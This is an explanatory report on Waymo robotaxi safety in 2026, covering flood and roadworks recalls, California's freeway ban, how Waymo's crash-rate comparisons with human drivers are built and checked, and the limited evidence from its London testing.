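Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta and several Texas cities. The Next Web counted five cities on 21 May, while the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week. According to AJC (2026), Waymo said only one car there had needed recovery and floods had temporarily held up "a handful" of others.

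Pausing the service protects passengers from floods but leaves them without a robotaxi in the rain. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, approved of the pause. But he told Transport Topics (*Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*) that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather too, because everyone else has to.

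Flooding was still a problem in November, when water rose as high as three feet (90 centimetres) in parts of San Francisco. Several Waymo cars stalled in traffic, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The recall requires cars to stop before they reach deep water, even if they block the street, so a car that stopped in the water would have repeated the original mistake.

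### Closure signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

Waymo began offering motorway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Within six months, its cars had driven into roadworks in two of those places, for different reasons.

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove into planned motorway roadworks in one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April. They had failed to recognise signs showing that a slip road was closed. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed on 17 June and amended on 2 July.

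A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix cases on 20 April, the day of the San Antonio flood. It restricted motorway driving until Waymo introduced measures including better awareness of closures. For planned roadworks, a company can get the closure times from the road authority and mark the slip road as closed on its map, so that the car doesn't depend on reading the sign.

The Bay Area cases were harder to fix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo blamed its software for wrongly giving priority to avoiding other motorway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the roadworks.

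Waymo did not identify the other hazards. One possibility is that a lorry might drift towards the car while the lane beyond the cones looks empty. The software will move the car into the empty lane to avoid the lorry unless it treats a coned-off lane as the greater danger. A car can make this mistake even if it has recognised the cones, so better information about planned closures would not be enough to prevent it. Waymo's "and/or" wording makes it unclear how many of the seven cars recognised the roadworks and went in anyway.

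*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger's post of 19 May about one such ride. The passenger wrote that they felt "utterly helpless" as the car drove through cones, swerved round large lorries and sped away from the police. This is one person's account, but it fits Waymo's description of cars passing between cones, and the recall later included a better response to emergency vehicles in roadworks.

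### The first motorway pause and the June recall

Waymo's safety committee met on 19 May and again restricted motorway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. The company stopped offering motorway rides anywhere in the country.

The safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 cars, all with the fifth-generation system, because only those could drive on motorways without a safety driver. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 entries into motorway roadworks, which matches the recall report's six incidents in Phoenix and seven cars in the Bay Area.

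Waymo's first recall filing, as published by NHTSA, described the remedy only as software improvements and extra operating procedures. According to the amended version, the new software was better at recognising motorway roadworks, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed down when it detected that the car might already be in them. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered roadworks.

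These changes addressed both kinds of failure. They also allowed for a car still entering a construction zone. This was sensible because staff cannot steer or brake the car, so they can do little when it is travelling at motorway speed among construction workers.

Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The company also told NHTSA that it began resuming motorway operations on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the restart on 29 July. Barmann wrote the next day that the cars would return to Bay Area motorways within days. Most likely, the cars spent about a month on motorways before the public could ride in them there, since Waymo usually tests a service before opening it.

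### California's order

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to slow or stop the traffic behind them, often so that workers can clear the road ahead. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

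The DMV's order took effect on Wednesday 11 November. The date caused some confusion because most reports appeared on 17 November, when the order became public. The department confirmed the 11 November start in an email that day, quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The restrictions apply to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

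Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the DMV, told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the cars were an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. He said the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures introduced after 18 May. The finding is about construction zones, but Groveman said the traffic break also contributed to the order.

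The traffic break suggests a possible gap in the June remedy. Part of that update improved how Waymo's cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it might be in roadworks. If the car on Interstate 280 detected no roadworks, that part of the update would not have helped it.

Waymo replied that its cars' encounters with the roadworks on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and nobody has contradicted this. Potter reported that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is harder to accept because the same kind of mistake had already led to a recall of 3,871 cars.

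Known entries into roadworks became less frequent, falling from 13 in just over five weeks in the spring to three in the 14 weeks or so between the late-July restart and 5 November. The update may have helped, but the cars returned to motorways gradually, so they may also have driven fewer motorway miles per week. Waymo has not published the mileage needed to compare the two periods. The DMV was concerned that the cars were still entering places where people work on foot after Waymo had said it had fixed the problem. The DMV did not have to show that the cars were getting worse.

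California's DMV updated its regulations on 28 April, gaining new enforcement tools, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly (2026). The paper describes the changes as the most significant since the department first allowed driverless cars in 2018.

### The second motorway pause

California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo also suspended driverless motorway rides everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had offered these rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance. It was still carrying passengers on ordinary streets and testing on motorways with safety drivers.

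This was the second nationwide motorway pause of the year. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said people expect the technology to work perfectly but shouldn't (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). He thought companies would earn more trust if they were open about the technology's limitations, including how much the cars rely on remote staff.

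The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reported that this means proving the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards on motorways. The department gave no timetable, and there was no report by early December that it had lifted the ban.

### Why London should care

Waymo's first passengers in London may not go near a motorway, because the service is likely to start in a small area without airport trips and London's motorways are mostly on the edge of the city. California has also let Waymo continue on ordinary streets.

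But the flood fault appeared on a 40 mph road, and London has roads with the same or higher limits, including much of the North Circular. London's cars use the fifth-generation system, which both recalls covered. Heavy summer storms can flood the city's streets with little warning, as they did in July 2021. Water mains also burst in dry weather, when weather alerts could not help, so the car would have to recognise that the water was dangerous and stop. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood from a burst main, but the company did not answer.

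Closed roads are also common in London. The Bay Area failure involved hazards on motorways, and Waymo may have fixed it by the time it applies for a permit. The Phoenix failure was more basic, since the cars did not recognise road closure signs. London's signs look different, and utility companies sometimes have to dig up a street before anyone can add the closure to a map.

The dates of the American incidents show another problem that would apply in any city.

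| Date in 2026 | Place | Known entries into motorway roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 5 November | Route 101 near Burlingame | 3 |

Of these 16 entries, 15 happened on three days. Waymo's cars share their software, so if it misreads a particular arrangement of cones, every car that arrives is likely to make the same mistake until somebody closes the route or changes the program. That is why a fault that shows up in a handful of cars leads to a recall of thousands. Human drivers misread roadworks too, but they differ in experience and judgement, so one driver's mistake is little guide to what the next will do.

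Shared software also makes fixes faster. Waymo updated its whole fleet in two weeks in June, and no one could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. But the first fixes to how the cars handle school buses, floods and roadworks did not end the incidents.

A small pilot in London would limit the harm from a shared fault, but it would also be a poor way to discover one. Forty cars, equal to about 1% of the American fleet, could drive for a year without meeting the conditions that seven cars mishandled in the Bay Area on one day. British officials will therefore need to know what went wrong in America and how Waymo tested each repair. Waymo's two restricted permits in California could also affect whether DVSA judges the company to be of good repute.

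## Do Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers?

Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on ordinary streets in the American cities where Waymo has driven most. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study published in July 2026 found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The evidence is weaker for cyclists and is not yet enough to show whether the cars prevent deaths. It also leaves out motorways, where California's DMV found in November that Waymo's cars were an imminent hazard.

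### The figures to June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash record on its Safety Impact page. The figures run to the end of June 2026, the latest available in late November, and cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars were in with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the car.

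| Kind of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

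The categories overlap. Waymo publishes the counts for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The other counts are calculated from its rates and percentages, so they could be slightly wrong.

The number of crashes means little without the mileage, because the fleet is growing. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its crash rate per mile had fallen.

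### How Waymo works out a percentage

The crash rate is the number of crashes per million miles driven. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes over 271.3 million miles, a rate of 0.026. The human benchmark, which is the estimated rate for human drivers on comparable roads, is about 0.343 for pedestrian injuries. That rate would produce 93 crashes over the same distance.

The reduction is one minus the ratio of the two rates:

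1 − (0.026 ÷ 0.343) = about 0.925

Waymo rounds this to 93%.

Because seven is a small number, the cars could drive the same distance again with the same underlying risk and have four such crashes, or eleven. Under a Poisson distribution, the usual model for how counts of rare events vary by chance, a count of seven is compatible at the usual 95% level with a long-run average between 2.8 and 14.4. Dividing those limits by 93 gives 3% to 16% of the human number, or a reduction of 84% to 97%. Waymo's formula also allows for chance in the human figures, but this makes almost no difference because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

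The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark, which the calculation can't reveal. If the correct benchmark were 50 crashes instead of 93, the true reduction would be 86%.

### What goes into the human benchmark

Waymo calculates its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. John Scanlon and other Waymo researchers described the method in a 2024 paper, and the company has since refined it. Several choices in the method affect how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers.

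When two human drivers hit each other, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the mileage figures include both cars. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles, not crashes. Across the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure overstates its crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

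Waymo excludes motorway crashes and mileage from its comparison with human drivers. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make the human crash rate too low a benchmark for a taxi that drives mostly in the city.

Crash rates also vary within a city, and robotaxis do much of their driving in busy districts. Waymo divides the map into small cells and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the cells where its cars drive most, which generally raises the benchmark. It can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Late-night driving is riskier, so the comparison is probably unfair to Waymo if its cars drive more at night than other cars do.

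**Unreported crashes.** Until June 2025, NHTSA made Waymo report any physical contact. It then set minimum levels of property damage similar to those for police reports. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which means about 100 happen for every 68 on record. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for injury crashes by 47%. Without that correction, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that the true figure may differ between cities.

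Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury. This objection therefore applies less to those comparisons, which may understate Waymo's advantage.

The correction for location matters most, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes Waymo would expect human drivers to have. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction is about 73%.

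### What the published studies found

Waymo's researchers have published a series of papers using these methods. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. A 2025 paper by the same team extended the work to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Both papers appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

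The crash types help to explain the overall result. In the latest figures, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. A driverless car can avoid pulling out in front of other vehicles, but it can do much less to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

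Insurance claims are a different test, because a successful claim against Waymo's policy suggests that its car was at least partly to blame. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, studied such claims with Waymo. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers in the same postal districts, and there were no injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which reviews the research, gives that study's reductions as 88% for property damage claims and 92% for injury claims. Compared only with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

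The claims studies are less independent of Waymo than Swiss Re's involvement suggests. Four of the larger study's six authors also worked on Waymo's 7.1-million-mile paper. Waymo says the larger study is still under peer review.

The best independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. To avoid guessing how many crashes human drivers don't report, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted the "maybes" as reportable.

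Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less common. IIHS paid for the study, which had been submitted to a journal but not yet published.

The researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo's cars had 372 crashes of any size in the sample, and the researchers estimated that people would have reported 17% of them. To match the human rate, people would have had to report about 203, which is more than half and would include many scrapes.

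The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent paper, compares the mix of crashes that driverless cars have with the mix for human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as it ran into them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path, and crashes involving only one vehicle, also made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Most of the driverless cars in the data were Waymo's. This method can't show whether driverless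 cars crash less often overall, but the results fit the pattern in Waymo's figures.

### Can outsiders trust the company's data?

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its employees wrote most of the early research. The company responds that others can check its work. It bases its crash counts on reports that it must file with NHTSA, lists the reports it used, and lets anyone download its mileage and benchmark data. NHTSA can investigate if it suspects that reports are missing.

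That makes it hard for Waymo to hide a serious crash, but outsiders still depend on the company for mileage figures and crash descriptions. No federal rule requires Waymo to publish its mileage, so IIHS had to use the company's own figures. Jang used an AI model to read companies' own descriptions of their crashes and compared its answers with the separate fields that record where the vehicles touched. Those fields showed the self-driving car striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them that way from the descriptions.

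Jang therefore used the contact fields rather than the descriptions to work out who hit whom. IIHS relied on the descriptions, so its finding that Waymo rarely struck other vehicles may be a little too favourable. The total number of crashes is less affected, because a crash is counted however the company describes it.

IIHS also has some connection to Waymo, because Teoh and Kidd had worked with Waymo employees on a checklist for studies of this kind. But they used a different method from Waymo's, and their San Francisco result was much less favorable to the company.

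### Why San Francisco looks so different

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. Its benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but IIHS found a rate of about 1.3, roughly a fifth of that. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure to 1.9, still far below Waymo's benchmark.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself during the study. Crashes are more frequent on dense city streets, so the IIHS benchmark is probably too low for Waymo. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site on street safety, suggested that inconsistent reporting to the police might also explain the smaller reduction. The federal mileage estimate for the area also changed sharply in 2024, and the IIHS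 researchers thought the change might be an error.

Waymo's benchmark is a better match for where its cars go, but a fivefold difference needs more explanation than the company has given. A rough check on the overall result is to use IIHS's human injury rates for all four cities, with no correction for unreported crashes or for busy districts. Weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city, those rates average about 1.4 per million miles, more than twice Waymo's 0.67. This check is harsh on Waymo because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-recorded injuries for human drivers. The reduction could therefore be smaller than 82%, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

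### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in the AV Act. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline, and Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a driverless service safe.

Waymo replies that the average driver is the right benchmark for judging whether its cars make today's roads safer. It also says nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Waymo therefore can't compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, although it uses its NIEON model to make a similar comparison for individual crashes.

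Waymo's cars may well crash less than careful drivers, but no study has shown it. The cars had 18% as many injury crashes as the average driver, so a careful driver would need to avoid more than four in five of the average driver's injury crashes to match them. That would be hard, because careful drivers also get hit by careless ones. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than careful drivers.

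Professional drivers are another useful comparison for a taxi company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers over about a million miles of its pilot, while Cruise, then its main rival in the city, had a much higher one. The Waymo sample was small and is now old. The result for Cruise shows why one company's safety record isn't evidence that another company's cars are safe.

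Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, regards human drivers as a reasonable starting point but doesn't think matching them is enough. He told Sataua that people expect machines to do better than humans, and that a company that wants to expand has "gotta be magnitudes safer". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. By Waymo's figures, its cars meet that test for serious injury crashes, with about 19 times fewer than human drivers, but not for injury crashes overall, where the factor is between five and six.

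### New software and familiar roads

Reimer also pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of the miles in its statistics. Waymo pools every driverless mile since it began, arguing that splitting the record by software version would leave too few crashes in each part to analyse.

Waymo also reported 82% fewer injury crashes for its first 170 million miles, through the end of 2025. By June 2026 it had added 100 million more, over a third of its whole record. If the newer software had been much worse, the combined figure would have fallen. It stayed at 82%, so the reduction over those 100 million miles must also have been close to 82%, unless the benchmark changed a lot. The match is not exact, because Waymo added Atlanta to the analysis during that time.

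This is good evidence against a general decline in safety, but an average can hide a fault that lasts a few weeks or appears only in unusual conditions. It also gives little information about the sixth-generation hardware, which started driving without safety drivers only in February 2026.

Where Waymo's cars drive also limits these comparisons. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark partly accounts for this by using human crashes from the same areas, but it does not show how the cars would perform elsewhere, and none of the cities in the figures gets much snow. The IIHS comparison also could not adjust for speed limits. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the police records often omitted the limit. If Waymo's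 cars drove more on slow roads, that could explain part of their lower injury rate.

The data gap is largest for motorways. Waymo says it has too few motorway miles for a useful comparison, and the IIHS data included no driverless motorway trips. The 82% figure is therefore consistent with California's ban and can't be used to argue against it.

### Do empty cars make the figures look better?

A Waymo car on its way to collect someone may be empty, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person who could get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars in reportable crashes were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars.

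Jang estimated the size of this effect. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injured someone. They did not explain why driverless cars crashed less often.

The airbag figure is Waymo's best evidence that empty cars don't fully explain its lower injury rate. Airbags in its cars open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were also down by 82%. Having no passengers also doesn't make a car less likely to injure pedestrians or cyclists.

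Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If that were true everywhere, Waymo would drive about two miles for every mile it carried someone, and its injury crash rate would be about 1.35 per million passenger-carrying miles, or 64% below the human benchmark. At that rate, replacing private car journeys with robotaxi trips would still reduce injury crashes, but replacing walks or bus rides could increase them by putting extra cars on the road.

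### Harm without a crash

These statistics don't count an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late because a robotaxi is in its way. They also don't count a car passing a school bus as children get off, or driving through a motorway construction site, if it hits nobody. Waymo fairly points out that the incidents behind California's ban hurt nobody, but crash counts can't show whether a car is safe or has just been lucky until it has had many chances to hit someone.

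Waymo includes crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its cars that has stopped in the road, but leaves out those in which nothing touches the Waymo. If a cyclist swerved round a stationary robotaxi and collided with a van, the comparison would not count it. Waymo excludes these crashes because police records don't list untouched vehicles either, so the rule is fair to both sides. But the omission could matter more for cars that tend to stop when they are unsure.

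Human drivers also block ambulances and pass stopped school buses, but no one publishes a good national rate for either. Regulators could supply part of the missing data by requiring companies to report such events per million miles or, for school buses, per encounter.

### From minor bumps to deaths

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is strong for crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's researchers, Swiss Re and IIHS used different records and methods, and all found large reductions. The size of the reduction is less certain, and the IIHS estimate of 68% is the most cautious of the recent ones. For the smallest bumps there is almost no fair comparison, because Waymo's sensors record contact that a human driver might not notice.

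The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is also strong for crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. The IIHS figure of 81% fewer injury crashes is based on 14 Waymo crashes, and the companies' reports did not give the severity of another seven. If all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would have been about 72%. The airbag figure is probably the most reliable of Waymo's own results, because it doesn't depend on the correction for unreported crashes or on the number of passengers.

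The difference between Waymo's three serious-injury crashes and the expected 58 is too large to be luck. The exact percentage is less certain, because Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Even six more serious crashes would leave a reduction of 84%. But IIHS did not test this category separately, so the evidence comes mainly from the company.

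Waymo's results for pedestrians and cyclists also lack independent confirmation. IIHS counted one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The pedestrian rate was 76% below the human rate, but with only one crash, the true rate could have been higher than the human rate. For cyclists, Waymo's rate was 19% higher than the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high. This does not show that the cars are dangerous to cyclists, because the IIHS benchmark included suburbs where few people cycle, and companies had to report even very minor contact with a cyclist. Waymo's larger count, nine crashes against an expected 65, is more informative, but an outside team needs to repeat the analysis with the newer data.

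It isn't yet clear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have had about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo doesn't publish its fatal crashes as a separate category and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Any fatal crashes it has confirmed are among its three crashes with serious injury or worse. If none of the three was fatal, that would be good evidence that the cars prevent deaths, but if all three were, the difference from six could easily be chance.

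Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but the simulations covered only crashes that humans had caused or failed to avoid, so they don't measure how often the software would cause a fatal crash of its own.

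## What is known about Waymo's safety in London?

Waymo's record in London is too short, and too little of it is public, to show whether its software drives better or worse there than people do. There is no confirmed report of anyone being hurt while the software was driving. But Waymo has not published how far the software has driven in London or how often safety drivers have had to take over. The case for its safety there therefore depends on its American record, and on how well that record applies to a city with different streets and fewer road deaths.

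### How far the cars have driven

Waymo's staff began driving the cars by hand in December 2025, according to *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (Leggett, 2026). Waymo says they had covered "tens of thousands of miles" by mid-April. That is too few miles to say much about safety. In a typical recent year, around 25,000 people are hurt on London's roads over roughly 20 billion vehicle miles, or about one casualty every 800,000 miles.

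Waymo's software has been driving in London since April, with a fleet that grew to about 100 cars. In June, Waymo's American cars each averaged a little over 1,000 miles a week. If 100 London cars had matched that from mid-April to early December, they would have covered about 3.4 million miles. The true figure is probably much lower, because London traffic is slow and people still do some of the driving. Even over 3.4 million miles, ordinary traffic would produce only about four casualties, and Waymo's cars had safety drivers to catch mistakes.

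The number of takeovers by safety drivers would be informative only with context, because a nervous driver takes over often and a company can lower its count by testing on easy streets. The more important figure is how many takeovers prevented a crash. Waymo could estimate this by running each takeover again in simulation, without the driver stepping in.

### Who was driving when things went wrong?

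In late April a Waymo car drove into a crime scene in Harlesden, north-west London, where police were dealing with a double stabbing. Waymo said a person was in control of the car, according to Highways News' *Spitalfields residents being regularly woken by 'lost' Waymo vehicles*. DM News, a website for drivers, reported that Waymo had suspended that person.

The best-known complaint comes from Elder Street, a cul-de-sac in Spitalfields. From the start of May, Waymo cars repeatedly drove in during the early hours and reversed out with their warning sounds on. The BBC's *'Lost Waymo test car keeps waking us up'* reported that the company apologised and blocked its cars from the street, but they then entered from a connecting road, which was also a dead end. In June, one car woke residents at 5.30 am. Waymo apologised again and blocked more roads.

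It isn't certain who was driving on Elder Street. Waymo said "drivers" had to make the turns, which suggests that people were steering. But it responded by blocking roads for the whole fleet, so a computer may well have chosen the route. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told Saskia Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that the cars were there to collect data and now had enough. He said few cars in a real service would ever need to go there. If so, the cars weren't lost, but it is unclear why they needed to visit the same dead end so often.

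In May, a dashcam video appeared to show someone throwing a brick at a Waymo, which then pulled away through a red light. DM News concluded that the safety driver must have been driving, because the software would not be expected to run a red light. That is plausible, but the site cited no confirmation from Waymo. A car with no one at the wheel would have had to get its passengers out of the same situation.

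The only documented incident that risked injury happened late on Saturday 27 June, when a Waymo pulling out of a queue to turn right hit an oncoming motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in south London. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric* (O'Malley, 2026) describes the collision. Waymo told O'Malley that one of its specialists was driving manually, that the collision was at low speed, and that the motorcyclist could stand and walk and declined an ambulance.

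O'Malley understands that the software had been driving along the Old Kent Road, and that the safety driver switched it off while the car was stopped in traffic, then pulled out. He treats the collision as another example of the danger of human drivers. The collision isn't evidence that the software hit anyone, but it doesn't show that the software would have made the turn safely. Nobody has said why the driver took over. The car's left-hand drive would have given the driver a poorer view of oncoming traffic, though there is no evidence that this caused the collision.

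American rules require companies to report a crash if the self-driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if a person took over just before impact. A similar rule in Britain would stop arguments about whether such crashes count.

*Robotaxis* (Noble, 2026) mentions in passing that a Waymo drove the wrong way down an underpass. This is the most alarming incident and the one about which least is known. Noble gives no date or place and does not say whether a person or the software was driving. If the software was driving, this would be the most serious error reported in London so far, whereas a human driver's mistake would be evidence about how Waymo trains its staff. Waymo's records should show which was driving.

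Most of these incidents became public because a neighbour complained or someone filmed them. Fewer people are filming on a quiet street at 4 am than on Harlesden High Street, so the list is probably incomplete.

### Fewer deaths to prevent

London had fewer road deaths per resident in 2024 than the American cities where Waymo operates. These rates are calculated from figures from the Department for Transport, TfL, NHTSA and the American cities' own counts.

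| Place | Road deaths in 2024 | Deaths per 100,000 residents | Deaths per billion vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1,602 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| London | 110 | 1.2 | about 5.5 |
| United States | about 39,300 | 12 | 12 |
| Los Angeles | about 300 | 8 | not available |
| San Francisco | just over 40 | 5 | not available |

San Francisco's total fluctuates from year to year, and was 26 the year before. London looks much safer than the rest of Britain per resident but not per mile. This is partly because Londoners drive less and partly because the national figure includes motorways, which have few deaths per mile driven.

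About four in five of the people killed or seriously injured on London's roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, compared with just over half in Great Britain as a whole. In the United States these groups make up a little over a third of road deaths, although in Los Angeles pedestrians alone account for about half. Waymo's safety in London would therefore depend heavily on how well its cars protect people outside them. Independent researchers have not yet confirmed Waymo's good American results for cyclists.

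Britain's lower death rate also makes an improvement harder to prove. Over 250 million miles, human driving would be expected to result in three deaths at the American rate and 1.2 at the British rate. If a robotaxi fleet drove that far without a death, that would be just enough evidence in America to suggest that it is no worse than human drivers, but in Britain it could easily be luck. An 80% cut would also save fewer lives per mile in Britain, because fewer people die per mile there.

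### How many miles would settle it?

If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would have produced the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the highest death rate compatible with *n* miles and no deaths is about 3/*n*.

To show that the fleet is no worse than British traffic, 3/*n* must be no higher than 4.8 deaths per billion miles:

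*n* = 3 ÷ 4.8 billionths = 625 million miles

The British death rate moves by a few per cent in most years, which would change the answer by about as much.

In June, Waymo said its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, according to Koopman. With 3,871 cars, that is about 54,000 miles per car per year. At that rate, 300 cars in London would take 39 years to drive 625 million miles, and 500 cars would take 23 years. Pilot permits are expected to last 12 to 18 months.

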